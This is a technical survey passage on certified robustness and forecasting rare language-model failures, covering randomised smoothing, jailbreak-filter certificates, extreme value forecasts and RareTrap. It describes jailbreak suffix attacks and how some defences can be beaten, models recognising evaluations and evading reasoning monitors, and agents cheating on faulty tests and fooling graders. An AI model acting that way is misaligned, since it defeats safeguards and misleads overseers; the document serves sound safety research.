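Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." The paper's counterexample takes an ordinary network that is easy to fool and rounds every colour value to one of 255 levels before it enters the network. Rounding hardly changes the image, so the network is still easy to fool, but its output is now flat between levels and jumps from one level to the next. Random points almost never fall exactly on a jump,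 so every sampled slope is zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust.

The theorem behind CLEVER excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. If a network has a single input and the ramps cover a billionth of each step, the slope on a ramp is a billion times that of the original network, but 512,000 samples will almost certainly all land on the flat parts.

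Goodfellow adds that every function computed on a digital computer is a step function at a fine enough scale, because the computer rounds. Rounding can make a nonzero slope look like zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input, and who can therefore leave the staircase out when calculating slopes. They tested this on a 121-layer network with 100 ImageNet photographs and random target labels. Coarser rounding of the colour values lowered the average score from 0.36 to 0.26, and JPEG compression lowered it to 0.28, so neither made the network look more robust.

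This works for a staircase the designer knows about, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for, but not for steep regions that arise in training and go unnoticed. CLEVER is therefore an estimate, not a bound. Nothing ensures that the fitted L is high enough, and the score has no confidence level.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier so that nobody has to estimate its steepest slope. The computer makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to every colour value, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the photograph can change before the vote can. If a noisy copy gets the label "dog" with probability p, and p is above one half, the vote remains "dog"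 for every change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a fraction p of a bell curve to lie below it. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for p = 0.84 and about 2 for p = 0.977.

To see why, picture the noisy copies as a cloud of points around the photograph. Changing the photograph shifts the whole cloud. We know only that a fraction p of the original cloud falls in the "dog" region, so we have to assume that this region has the worst possible shape. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst shape has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with "dog" on the near side and everything else beyond it. Only distance along the shift then matters, and the boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the photograph because a fraction p of the cloud lies on the near side. If the photograph moves to the boundary, half the cloud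 is on each side and the vote is tied. After any smaller change, "dog" still has a majority.

The proof assumes nothing about the network, so a staircase or an undiscovered steep region cannot invalidate it. It also works for networks of any size.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, but the computer can estimate it by sampling. Take σ = 0.5 and suppose that all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, but with 99.9% confidence, p is at least

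0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993.

Φ⁻¹ of this number is about 3.81, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9. If a million copies all agreed, the radius would rise only to about 2.2. If 99% of the 100,000 copies agreed, it would fall to about 1.15. Unlike CLEVER, the method does not extrapolate beyond its samples, and the chance of a false certificate for any one photograph is at most 0.1%.

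In 2019 randomised smoothing was the only certified method that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues tested it on 500 of them. The last column of the table converts each radius into an equal change to every colour value, in steps of 1/255.

| Radius | Noise (σ) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Equal change to every value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.3 steps |
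| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 0.7 steps |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 1.3 steps |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 2.0 steps |

### What the radius covers

The certificate covers only the vote, not the network, so a company that wants the guarantee has to use the vote in its product. More noise allows a larger radius but makes photographs harder to recognise, even for the networks that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy photographs.

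Each certificate took 110 seconds. An ordinary prediction needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds with 100. But with so few copies, the system declined to answer for 12% of photographs because the vote was too close to call. An attacker can also make the system decline by changing a photograph by just under the certified radius, which brings the vote close to a tie.

A change of length 1 can alter one colour value by the full 255 steps, or 100 values by 25 steps each. Turning the camera slightly alters nearly every value, and the resulting change can easily exceed the radius even though the picture still shows the same dog.

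The certificate also weakens if we measure a change by the largest alteration to any single value, as the local robustness proofs did. If all d values change by the same amount, the Euclidean length is √d times that amount. A radius of 1.9 therefore allows every value to change by about 8.7 steps in a small CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, but by only 1.25 steps in an ImageNet photograph. A better proof for the same noise would not help, because Cohen and colleagues show that for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same p would switch its vote. They also point out that larger photographs remain recognisable under more noise, which offsets part of the loss. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to cover other kinds of change with other noise, and a series of negative results about smoothing.

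### Erasing tokens from a prompt

Bell-curve noise makes no sense for words, so researchers have tried deleting, hiding or replacing parts of a prompt instead. The earliest certificate of this kind, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), uses no randomness. It covers attacks that add a string of tokens, often gibberish, to a harmful request. The method, erase-and-check, runs a filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until d tokens have been removed. The system rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. If an attacker has added at most d tokens to the end, one of the versions is the original request, so the system catches every such attack on a request that the filter recognises as harmful.

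A filter based on the language model Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 harmful requests, and a smaller filter trained for the task detected all 120 in its test set. These are also the certified detection rates under attack, although by the rule of three, detecting all 120 is consistent with a miss rate of up to 2.5%. With d = 20, the system let through at least 97% of harmless prompts.

The number of shortened versions the filter has to check depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 40-token prompt, the filter has to check 20 versions if the attacker can add a block of up to 20 tokens only at the end, and 610 if the block can go anywhere. If the attacker can scatter up to six tokens through the prompt, there are about 4.6 million versions.

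The certificate covers only added tokens. An attacker who rewords the request creates a new prompt, which the filter may not recognise. A few added tokens can also make a request harmless. "How do I kill my neighbour" becomes a gardening question when "'s dandelions" is added, but the certificate guarantees that the system still rejects it.

All of this depends on the filter, and filters have gaps. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) analysed three filters for toxic text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. In every configuration, it found a point inside a region of harmful content where the filter would let the input through. As with the sentence classifiers in the verification competition, some of these points may not correspond to any real text.

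### Hiding tokens at random

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, apply smoothing itself to such a filter. In one version, the computer makes many copies of a prompt and hides each token with probability β. Suppose that an attacker replaces d tokens. A copy hides all of them with probability β^d, and the filter then reads exactly what it would have read without the attack. If it flags a fraction p of the copies of the original prompt, it must therefore flag at least

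p − (1 − β^d)

of the copies of the altered one. With β = 0.1 and two replaced tokens, this is at most 1%, even if p is 1. Chen and colleagues therefore reject a prompt if the filter flags as few as one copy in 22,000. With a threshold of one half, or even one tenth, their average certified radius is zero.

They ran a million copies of each of 50 harmful requests. With GPT-4o as the filter, the average certificate covered about two replaced tokens. This is close to the useful limit for such short requests because, by their count, changing about three tokens is enough on average to remove the harmful meaning. A larger certificate would therefore cover harmless prompts too.

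Larger radii need careful interpretation. In a test modelled on attacks that add a suffix, the smoothing left the first ten tokens unchanged and replaced others at random. The average radius for a Llama 3 filter rose from 3.7 tokens at β = 0.1 to 11.5 at β = 0.5. It was infinite at β = 1 because the filter can then read only the first ten tokens, so changing the rest has no effect.

These certificates apply to the filter's decision about a prompt, not to the model's reply. Chen and colleagues outline a certificate for the reply, which would need a perfect judge of what is safe, but they expect it to be difficult in practice.

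Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use an ordinary majority vote and hide tokens only in the user's part of the prompt. After they trained Llama 3 to cope with the gaps, the success rate of one type of attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. Their certificate, however, is unsafe as published. If h is the probability that a copy hides every changed token, the vote is safe when

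p − (1 − h) > 1/2,

whereas their condition amounts to p − (1 − h) > 0. Suppose that each copy shows five of a prompt's ten tokens and the attacker changes one token, so h is one half. If the model refuses 90% of the copies of the original prompt, the left side is 0.4 and the published condition certifies the prompt. But if the model complies whenever it can read the changed token, it refuses only 45% of the copies, and the attacker wins the vote.

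### Guarantees that assume the attack is fragile

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents SmoothLLM, a defence inspired by randomised smoothing. SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's replies by majority vote. Its original guarantee assumes that an attack string always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025). The attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but their success rate did not drop to zero. In one test on Llama 2, the fitted curve levels off at 1.3%.

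Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore allow a small fraction ε of the changed copies to succeed. In their example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and each copy changes 24 characters at random. At least six of these fall in the attack string about 98% of the time. If ε is 5%, each copy defeats the attack with a probability of at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. The attack then succeeds on a majority of ten copies about once in 50,000 attempts.

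The weak point is ε, which comes from the average success rate of known attacks. An average of 5% could mean that every attack string works on 5% of its copies, or that one string in twenty works on all of its copies. In the second case, an attacker who finds such a string wins the vote every time. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their fitted curves may not apply to other attacks or models, and they assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

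Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a step that turns each garbled copy back into normal text before the model reads it. For N copies, they guarantee that the defence works with probability 1 − ε, where ε is now the chance that the vote fails, if the model refuses a single copy with a probability of at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

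For a 95% guarantee, that is 89% with ten copies and 62% with a hundred. The formula is correct, but nobody knows the refusal probability for an attack that does not exist yet. Lin and colleagues assume that this probability rises at least in proportion to the amount of disruption, and they call the rate of increase a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant, such as L in CLEVER, only limits how fast a quantity can change, so it cannot ensure that the quantity rises. A new attack that survives most disruptions would therefore defeat the defence without contradicting the theorem.

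## Forecasting a language model's rarest failures from a small test

A smoothing certificate covers changes to a single prompt. A company that releases a chatbot also needs to know how the model will respond to millions of unrelated prompts, but it can test only a few thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to forecast from such a test how close the worst of the millions will come to causing a failure. Most of the researchers worked at the AI company Anthropic.

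### How close a prompt comes to failing

If 1,000 test prompts produce no harmful reply, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.3%, but a million prompts could still produce up to 3,000 failures. Jones and colleagues get more information from the same test by measuring the probability that each prompt makes the model show a specified behaviour, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability, p. A prompt can have a p above zero even if the model has refused it 999 times.

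The most direct way to measure p is to send the prompt many times and count the harmful replies, but this takes a lot of computing if p is small. In most cases, Jones and colleagues instead chose one harmful sentence and multiplied the probabilities of its tokens, which takes a single run of the network. This method misses every other wording of the same information, so it underestimates p. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that more precise estimates for individual prompts could improve the forecasts.

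A developer who knew p for all n prompts in a deployment could find the highest value among them, or the share of prompts above some threshold. If users send each prompt once and the replies are independent, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each of 100,000 prompts has a failure probability p of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is 99.995%, although each prompt would pass nearly any test.

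### The line through the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

s = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p and can be any real number, so a line fitted to the scores can be extended indefinitely without giving a probability above 1.

They assume that the highest scores have an exponential tail, so that

ln Pr[score > s] = a·s + b,

where a is negative. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score stands for roughly the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest for the top 1 in 100. Jones and colleagues fit the line to these ten scores by least squares. For a deployment of n prompts, they set the left side to ln(1/n) and solve for s.

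Suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts has a p of one in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. The score rises by 0.41 between them, and the line adds another 0.41 for every further factor of ten in rarity.

| Prompt | −ln p | Score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
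| Top 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| Top 1 in a million | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% |
| Top 1 in 10 million | 1.8 | −0.60 | 16% |

The forecast depends on the choice of score. A straight line in the logarithm of p also passes through the two measured points, but when we extend it, p grows a hundredfold at each step and reaches 100% at the top 1 in 100,000.

The theorem on maxima allows three families of distribution, and the exponential tail belongs to only one, the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues support choosing the Gumbel with an analogy to training. When developers train a language model with more computing power, the logarithm of its average loss falls along a fairly straight line. Picking the worst of more and more prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar line. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but evidence that it works has to come from experiments.

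Even a perfect line gives only the level that one prompt in n exceeds, not an upper limit. The highest value among n prompts is above that level about 63% of the time. A developer who expects 100,000 prompts and accepts only a 1% chance that any of them exceeds the forecast has to read the line at 1 in 10 million. In the example, that raises the figure from 1.7% to 16%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

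For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that helps with any request wrote 100,000 prompts for each question, meant to draw out the answer. They divided these prompts into small tests and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the base model behind each.

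They compared the line with a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest ten. The errors in the table are averages on a logarithmic scale, so "47-fold" means a typical forecast was 47 times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p in the deployment | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
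| Probability of at least one failure | 19-fold | 330-fold |

For the highest p, the line came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average to bring the overall average error to 47-fold. Many of these probabilities were so small that such an error makes little practical difference, and the average error in p itself was less than 0.02.

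Forecasts were more accurate with larger tests. The average error was about 100-fold with 100 test prompts and 22-fold with 1,000. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports that 86% of forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict behaviour across 90,000 were correct to within a factor of ten.

The line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. It is the safer of the two, but it underestimates too often to provide a safe bound. The forecast also has no confidence level, which Jones and colleagues leave to future work.

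In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least 100 for each of 10,000 prompts, and counted those that contained a key word from the answer. The average error was only about 1.5-fold. The probabilities of such replies were much larger than those of exact sentences, which left less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

In another experiment, which used no attacks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions with which a developer sets up a model for a particular job. Under these prompts, the same model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one of the two answers was a misaligned action, such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. The line's forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. When no system prompt in the test had pushed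 that probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points. Developers most need a forecast in those cases, and the line had only a small advantage there.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports another successful forecast, for 7,725 prompts made by rewording 309 harmful requests 25 times each. A random 30% of the prompts served as the test and the rest as the deployment. This task was much easier because the deployment was little more than twice the size of the test, and nearly every request in the deployment also had a version in the test.

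### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of input

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out mathematically where the errors come from. Apart from a remainder, which is small for some tails and large for others,

forecast − true highest score = noise + curvature − effect of missing kinds of input.

The noise comes from the random selection of prompts for the test and the deployment. It has the same distribution for every model, up to a scale factor, and it can be large because the line is fitted to ten points. If the top 1 in 1,000 prompt in the example above had a p of one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the top 1 in 100,000 prompt would be 18% instead of 1.7%. If p were one in 100,000, the forecast would be 0.03%.

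Noise also makes the line too high on average. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event. But the test sometimes includes a far rarer prompt, so the highest score's average rarity, on a logarithmic scale, is closer to 1 in 1,800. The lower scores have the same problem to a lesser degree, so the fitted scores rise too steeply. This probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues found more forecasts too high than too low. Schwarzer and Niekum show that assigning ranks differently removes the average error, though nothing removes the scatter.

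The forecast assumes that the scores follow a straight line. It is too high if the true scores level off, for instance because they are close to a maximum, and too low if they rise faster and faster.

The third term can only make the forecast too low. Anthropic compares the method to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from readings near the surface. But in many lakes the temperature drops suddenly some metres down, and this can't be predicted from the readings above. Similarly, a test may contain none of the rare prompts that cause the worst failures. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, just as EVT described only the ordinary runs of the program with one bad combination of inputs.

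Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The elicitation probability was the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and made each forecast from 44 prompts. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict. Among the Gemma models, the true highest probability was 55 times the forecast for the smallest, 5 times for the next and 246 times for the largest.

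A test of 44 prompts is very small, and Jones and colleagues used at least 100. But a larger test does not reliably reduce the error. Schwarzer and Niekum also made forecasts for the smallest Qwen3 model on a broader set of toxic or flagged prompts, always for a deployment ten times the size of the test. The forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and much too high with 25,000. The scores may level off near a maximum, although the researchers say this check does not settle whether they do.

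### Training a model to suit the forecast

No forecast from common prompts can succeed if a model's behaviour on them is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. Timing engineers did something similar when they put randomised caches into a processor so that extreme value theory would apply to its running times.

The training procedure starts with a large collection of prompts and repeatedly splits it at random into a small "test" and a large "deployment". For each split, it fits the line to the test scores, compares the line with the highest scores in the deployment, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the squared difference. A second term in the training loss penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

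This procedure has a loophole, because a forecast that is too low also becomes accurate if the test prompts become more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk.

In the first experiment, the system prompt gave a small Qwen3 model a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model's next token was the password. Most prompts used ordinary tricks, but 0.32% contained an attack string that a computer had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing no such string, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

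Training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not seen. A typical forecast was then off by a factor of about 2, down from about 50. Correcting the forecast afterwards, or training the model to leak less, reduced the squared error by less than a factor of 6.

In the second experiment, a program moved through a grid towards a goal, and about one layout in 700 was full of traps. The new method reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14. Ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15, but the new method had the lower error after a further correction to both forecasts.

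Forecasts in the password game improved partly because training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude and squeezed the scores together. Scores that hardly differ are easy to forecast. In a harder version of the game, the squared error fell by a factor of 185, but after adjusting for the squeezing, it was five times larger than before training. Schwarzer and Niekum treat the adjusted figure as a diagnostic and still count the squeezing as a real gain. For a developer who wants a safer model, the drop in risk matters more than the forecast.

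They also tried a gentler method that limits both the squeezing and the drop in risk. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, which roughly halves the error itself. Most or all of this gain remained with the squeezing removed. The model changed very little and still answered ordinary prompts normally.

In Schwarzer and Niekum's first attempt on the toxic prompts, the forecasts became much more accurate, but the models stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks. The term meant to preserve ordinary behaviour was computed on a token before the start of the reply, so it did not reflect the damage. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those runs as evidence for the method.

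A model could also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in the reply. A check for this sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Every score for a language model concerned a single token. Most important, the simulated deployments used in training contained the rare kind of input, so the method needs examples of it in advance and has not been shown to help against a kind of attack for which nobody has collected examples.

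### When real use differs from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. This was true by design in their experiments, since one model wrote all the prompts for a question from the same instruction. But real users change their behaviour. An attacker who finds a prompt with a 1.7% chance of producing a harmful reply can send it a hundred times and have a more than 80% chance of getting at least one. The attacker can also improve the prompt or pass it on to others.

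Checking that the test and deployment distributions look alike does not help much. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that they can be almost identical by two standard measures and still have very different extremes. Suppose a deployment has a million prompts, and two in a million are of a dangerous kind that never occurs in tests. The distributions are almost the same overall, but the dangerous prompts determine the highest score, which can be arbitrarily high.

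A developer needs a limit on how much more common risky prompts are in use than in the test. If prompts above any high score are at most ten times as common in use, the developer can account for this by making the forecast for ten times as many prompts. In the example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 1.7% to 6.5%. But nobody has a way to establish such a limit for future attackers.

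The usual remedy is to test on prompts from earlier use or from a small trial release. OpenAI estimates how often behaviours occur by simulating a deployment with realistic prompts, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this becomes imprecise for very rare events. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast after release, using the highest elicitation probability seen so far as a warning signal. This would catch gradual changes, but a sudden new attack could succeed before it shows up in the data.

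### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better in a test because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports increased signs that GPT-6.2 Astra detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, had run into the same problem with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. A correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

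The forecast cannot correct for this. Suppose that recognising the test makes every elicitation probability 100 times lower than in real use. In the example, the true values would be 0.01% for the top 1 in 100 prompts and 1% for the top 1 in 1,000. The line through those points gives 32% for the top 1 in 100,000, but the line through the test results gives 1.7%. The test results can still lie on a straight line, and a larger test of the same kind would only estimate the same wrong value more precisely.

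A network can recognise a test only from clues in its input, such as an artificial scenario or a file that looks planted. If a developer replays a real conversation exactly, with the same system prompt and tools, the elicitation probability is the same as it was for the user. Evaluation awareness is therefore one kind of difference between test and use, and realistic tests can reduce it. Such tests are easier to build for a single reply than for an agent that works for hours on live systems, where the developer has to imitate everything the agent might look at.

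### Failures that spread from one agent to another

The formula for the probability of at least one failure multiplies probabilities, so it assumes that failures are independent. This assumption is reasonable for separate conversations, but AI agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's output. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads in such teams, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

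When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% did. Rejecting the cheat was only partly effective. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none.

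These figures greatly change a forecast. If 16 agents each cheat with a probability of 7% and act independently, the chance that at least half of them cheat is about one in 200,000. But there is a 69% chance that at least one cheats in the first round. If the others then see that cheat accepted, and 94% of them follow, most of the team will be cheating in the second round. A test of single agents can measure the 7% correctly without revealing this. Program B had the same problem, since its individual running times were correct but treating them as independent gave the wrong total.

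Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a similar case from a Google DeepMind experiment. A hundred agents were working together on 71 mathematical problems and had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

Such incidents alone do not show how strong the influence is. In another case, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the message board that spread the cheating unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because Vaid decided what each agent saw, but they have other limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. None of the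 3,055 agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

Vaid recommends that tests of leading models let agents see the graded work of others. A developer could then estimate the failure rate separately for agents that have seen an accepted cheat and those that have not, much as Bozhko and colleagues divide a system's histories into groups. A cautious forecast must use the worst group's rate. For the model in the team example, that rate is 94%, which is too high to serve as a guarantee. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3.5% on its failure rate.

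## Measuring rare responses and extreme response lengths

The running time of a language model is much easier to bound than the content of its replies. One pass through a network usually takes the same steps whatever the input. If the processor needs at most 10 cycles to fetch and use each of the 13,000 weights and biases in an ACAS Xu network, this work takes at most 130,000 cycles, and the remaining steps are just as regular. A language model runs one such pass for each token it generates, up to the token limit. If no pass takes more than 50 milliseconds and the limit is 20,000 tokens, the model finishes its reply within 1,000 seconds of reading the prompt. The 50-millisecond bound must hold for the last passes, which take longest because attention processes all the earlier tokens.

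In a "mixture of experts" network, a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. The number of multiplications per token usually stays the same, but if many tokens go to the same sub-network, they may have to queue for the processor that holds it. A safe bound on response time has to cover the worst routing. It also has to allow for other users' requests on the same hardware, much as a bound for a multicore chip has to allow for programs on the other cores. An agent may also have to wait for outside tools, and the token limit does not cover that time.

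The token limit does not restrict what a reply contains, since a model can write something harmful in ten tokens. It also does not show how often replies reach the limit, which matters to a company that pays for the computing.

### Searching for ever longer replies

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* presents RareTrap, a method for estimating how often this happens. RareTrap needs a precisely defined source of random prompts. To generate a prompt, it draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve, turns them into 40 points by a fixed formula, and replaces each point with the nearest token. A token's position is the list of numbers that a language model uses to represent it. A small change in the 200 numbers usually gives a similar prompt.

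RareTrap then uses subset simulation, a method that engineers developed to estimate small failure probabilities. It starts with 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest replies. It makes small random changes to the numbers behind these prompts and accepts a new prompt only if its reply is at least as long as the shortest of those 100 replies. Another rule makes the numbers still follow the original bell curve. After 900 such steps it has a new set of 1,000 prompts with long replies, and it again keeps the 100 with the longest replies.

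The probability of a very long reply is the product of the probabilities at each stage:

Pr[very long] = Pr[long] × Pr[longer, if long] × … × Pr[very long, if nearly as long].

Four stages, each with a probability of 0.1, give an overall probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. This takes 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 replies. A tester who drew 3,700 prompts directly would have a 69% chance of seeing no such reply.

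In one test of the model Qwen3-14B, a tenth of the first replies had at least 330 tokens. Among replies of that length, a tenth had at least 562. Among those, 39% reached 20,000, so an estimated 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.39, or 0.39%, of replies reach 20,000 tokens. The lengths jump from hundreds to 20,000 because a reply that fails to stop tends to run to the tester's limit. The token limit is therefore a tight bound on length as well as a safe one. A curve fitted to the ordinary replies would probably miss the jump. Subset simulation can find it only if the prompts that produce endless replies resemble some of those that produce moderately long ones.

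### What RareTrap found in 12 models

The researchers tested ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all 12 produced replies of at least 20,000 tokens. With the same source of prompts, the estimated rate of such replies ranged from 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which reached that length on all 200 prompts it received. Claude's rate was low partly because a safety filter blocked 73% of the first prompts sent to it. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%, and in nearly all of its longest responses, hidden reasoning used every token, so the user would have received no text.

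The paper's abstract mentions estimates from as few as 200 replies. That was enough only if at least one prompt in ten triggered the behaviour, in which case RareTrap just counts occurrences and skips the later stages. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open models, half of which concerned length and half repetitive text. The other 24 took between 1,900 and 3,700 replies each.

The result depends heavily on where the prompts come from. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimate was 54.5% with prompts from the model's own token representations and 0.93% with prompts from those of a small Qwen model. Both figures can be correct because they describe different prompts. Neither estimates how often real users would get an endless reply, and the researchers present them only as a way to compare models under the same conditions.

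In four cases, the researchers repeated the estimate five times, and the averages agreed with direct sampling, but single estimates can be rough. In another test, an estimated 0.76% of Qwen3-14B's replies reached 32,768 tokens, about twice the 0.39% that had reached 20,000. If both tests drew prompts from the same source, the true rate could not be higher at 32,768 tokens, because every reply that long has already passed 20,000. Either random error accounts for the difference, or the two tests used different random formulas to make the prompts.

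### Ten thousand replies to the same question

The open models in these tests always chose the most probable token, so each prompt had only one reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measures how much sampled replies vary, using 313 harmful questions with no jailbreak added. The researchers sent each question to five models, once with the most probable token chosen every time and then 10,000 times with random sampling. A separate model judged the replies.

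| Model | Questions with a harmful reply, most probable tokens | Questions with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Small tests can also rank models wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful replies to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more once the researchers had drawn over 1,000 replies per question.

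With so many replies, the judge has to be extremely reliable. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of the questions would appear to have a harmful reply even for a perfectly safe model. The low figure for Olmo suggests the judge is wrong less often than that, at least on Olmo's replies.

### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 replies to every question is expensive. Importance sampling needs fewer because it draws them from a different model, which gives harmful replies more often, and then corrects for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability that the tested model gives reply x, and q(x) the probability that the sampling model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. Then

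Pr[harmful reply] = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x), with x drawn from q.

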